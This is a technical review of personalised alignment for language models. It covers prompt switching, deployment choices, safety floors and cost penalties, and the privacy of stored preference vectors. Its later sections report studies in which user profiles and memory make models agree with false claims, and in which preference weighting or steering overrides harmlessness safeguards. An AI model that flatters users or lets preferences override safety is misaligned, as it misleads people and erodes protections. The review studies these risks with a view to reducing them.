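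The paper's proof suggests that the full method amounts to switching between two prompts every few tokens. Suppose the drafting prompt gives "solar" a probability of 70% and "photovoltaic" 30%, while the judging prompt gives them 40% and 60%. The system keeps a drafted "solar" four times in seven and otherwise writes "photovoltaic". The final probabilities are 40% and 60%, the same as the judging prompt's, so the drafting prompt has no effect on them.

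Switching may still help, because the model sees one preference at a time. Across nine base models, *Persona-judge* won 68% to 89% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 on P-Soups against ordinary prompting with the same preferences. It lost to ordinary prompting on correctness with three of the nine models. It took about 9 seconds whether there were one, two or three preferences. It has no setting for making a preference stronger.

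### Three common cases

If a model is available only through an API, the developer should first put the user's preference next to the question, then add a few retrieved examples. If users are still dissatisfied, the developer should generate several answers and have a separate model choose one, after checking that its choices match the users'. Token steering is rarely practical here because, even if the API returns scores for the most likely tokens, the developer would have to send a new request for every token. REAR needs the probability of a finished answer under a second prompt, which many APIs don't provide.

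An open model with many users allows every method, so the order matters:

1. Measure how well a written preference and retrieved examples work.
2. For short outputs, try drawing several answers and ranking them.
3. Try steering if users can't describe what they want, if they need adjustable strength, or if the base model rarely writes suitable answers, as with humour in PAD's tests.
4. Keep steering only if users prefer the result to the best prompt in blind comparisons.
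5. Consider private adapters for heavy users who have supplied enough data.

On a phone or laptop, memory is the main constraint, and a device with one user gains nothing from sharing a reward model among thousands of people. For a base model with about 1 billion parameters, a reward model of the same size would add 2.5 GB, while an adapter with PAD's settings would add only about 11 MB. It is therefore usually better to start with a short written preference and then train a private adapter. If there is too little data to train an adapter, steering may be worth the extra memory, because small models make poor use of examples in the prompt.

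### Limits that a preference can't override

If harmlessness is one weight among several, a user's preference vector can override it, as PARM's answers about insurance fraud showed. A minimum weight for harmlessness helps but doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety, because a large enough reward for something else can still outweigh it. PAD's 4,096 learned weights also have no labels, so a developer can't simply find the one for harmlessness and protect it.

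A fixed floor makes safety a requirement. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes maximising one quality, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above a floor. In a preliminary test, of the answers that a reward model scored at −12 or higher on a scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged more than 90% harmless. The rest met the floor without being judged harmless, so the floor's reliability depends on the reward model's accuracy. The method also applies the floor to the expected score of the continuation, so an individual answer can still fall below it.

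Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a separate cost model for harm and subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward:

$$r_\mu(x,y)=r(x,y)-\mu\,c(x,y)$$

Chittepu and colleagues choose the penalty $\mu$ on a small set of prompts so that the average cost meets a limit. Average cost under the ideal reweighted model never rises as $\mu$ increases, so a simple search finds the right value. For complete answers, this maximises reward under a limit on expected cost. For token-by-token steering, they describe it as a heuristic. Choosing among complete answers also gave the best results of the frozen-model methods they tested.

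Personalisation complicates the calibration because the right value of $\mu$ depends on the reward. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write a harmful answer with a cost of 1 and a safe one with a cost of 0, and the harmful answer's reward is higher by 2. With a KL coefficient of 1, setting $\mu$ to 4.2 reduces the probability of the harmful answer to 10%. For a user whose weights double the reward difference to 4, the same $\mu$ gives a probability of 45%. The developer would need to calibrate $\mu$ for each user, or set it for the most extreme preference vector the system allows. Even then, the limit applies to an average, so the system can meet it while producing a few seriously harmful answers if the rest are safe.

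Token-score steering can weaken safeguards that a model learned in training, so safety tests of the unsteered model are not enough. Developers should also test the steered model at the highest strength and with the most extreme preference vectors that users can set. A separate model should check each finished answer without seeing the user's vector. If the system samples several answers, it can discard those that fail and apply the preference only to the rest. If a steered answer fails, the system can replace it with one from the base model, after checking that answer too.

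In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) propose setting limits in three tiers. Law sets the outer limit, organisations add their own rules within it, and users choose freely within both. A lower tier can't override a higher one. In a steering system, the first two tiers would determine the safety floor, and the preference vector would cover users' choices, such as length, tone and reading level.

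### Flattery

A system can also serve a user badly by agreeing too much. Kirk and colleagues warned that personalised models could reinforce people's existing beliefs. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, defines this kind of sycophancy as putting agreement with the user ahead of objectivity or accuracy. For example, it tests whether an assistant agrees with a "memory" it never stored.

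*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurement of how much a user profile in the prompt makes models agree when they should object. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from simulated users whose claims were false, disputed or impossible to verify. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the cause was probably the match with the user rather than the extra text. Prompting therefore has its own drawback, though it is often the best way to personalise.

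Memory systems can make sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy from models with such systems than from models that read the earlier conversation, and finds that extracting memories substantially increases it. One likely reason is that extraction often leaves out what the assistant said, including any corrections, which would explain why one of the paper's proposed remedies is to keep the assistant's turns. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles increased agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model builds poor profiles.

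These studies put personal information in the model's context and did not test reward-guided decoding. Steering could still have the same problem, because a reward model fitted to someone who often chooses agreeable answers will learn to favour agreement. In three public preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak average preference for agreeable responses, and it was often concentrated where agreement was appropriate. But an average over many annotators doesn't measure how strongly any one person prefers flattery.

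Automated labels may also encourage flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded responses that "validate their views". They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on criteria for 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery. It agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria favoured the opposite values. A developer who trains a reward model on a label such as "supportive" should therefore check how the labelling model applies it.

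A sensible precaution is to store users' style preferences but not their opinions. The developer can then ask the model the same factual questions, including some that contain a false claim, with different users' vectors. The tone may change, but the facts and corrections should stay the same.

### Stored preferences

The comparisons used to learn a preference vector can include private questions about health, money or relationships. Kirk and colleagues list privacy and profiling among the main risks of personalisation, and argue that both are more likely when a system infers traits from behaviour than when users state them. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) calls for technical and operational safeguards. *EXACT* adds that token steering may require sending personal signals to the model, which raises privacy concerns when the model runs on someone else's server.

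Deleting the comparisons after fitting the vector reduces the amount of sensitive text in storage, but makes the vector harder to replace. Its weights are meaningful only for the backbone that learned the features. If the developer retrains the backbone, the old vector may stop working, and the user would then have to provide new comparisons. A written description is easier to reuse, and users can read it before agreeing to have it stored.

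The vector may also reveal something about the user, especially to anyone who can compare it with the vectors of people whose traits they know. Developers should protect it as personal data, store it separately from the user's identity, and delete it on request. Unless the system uses named attributes, as Drift does, the user's only practical choices are to keep the whole vector or delete it.
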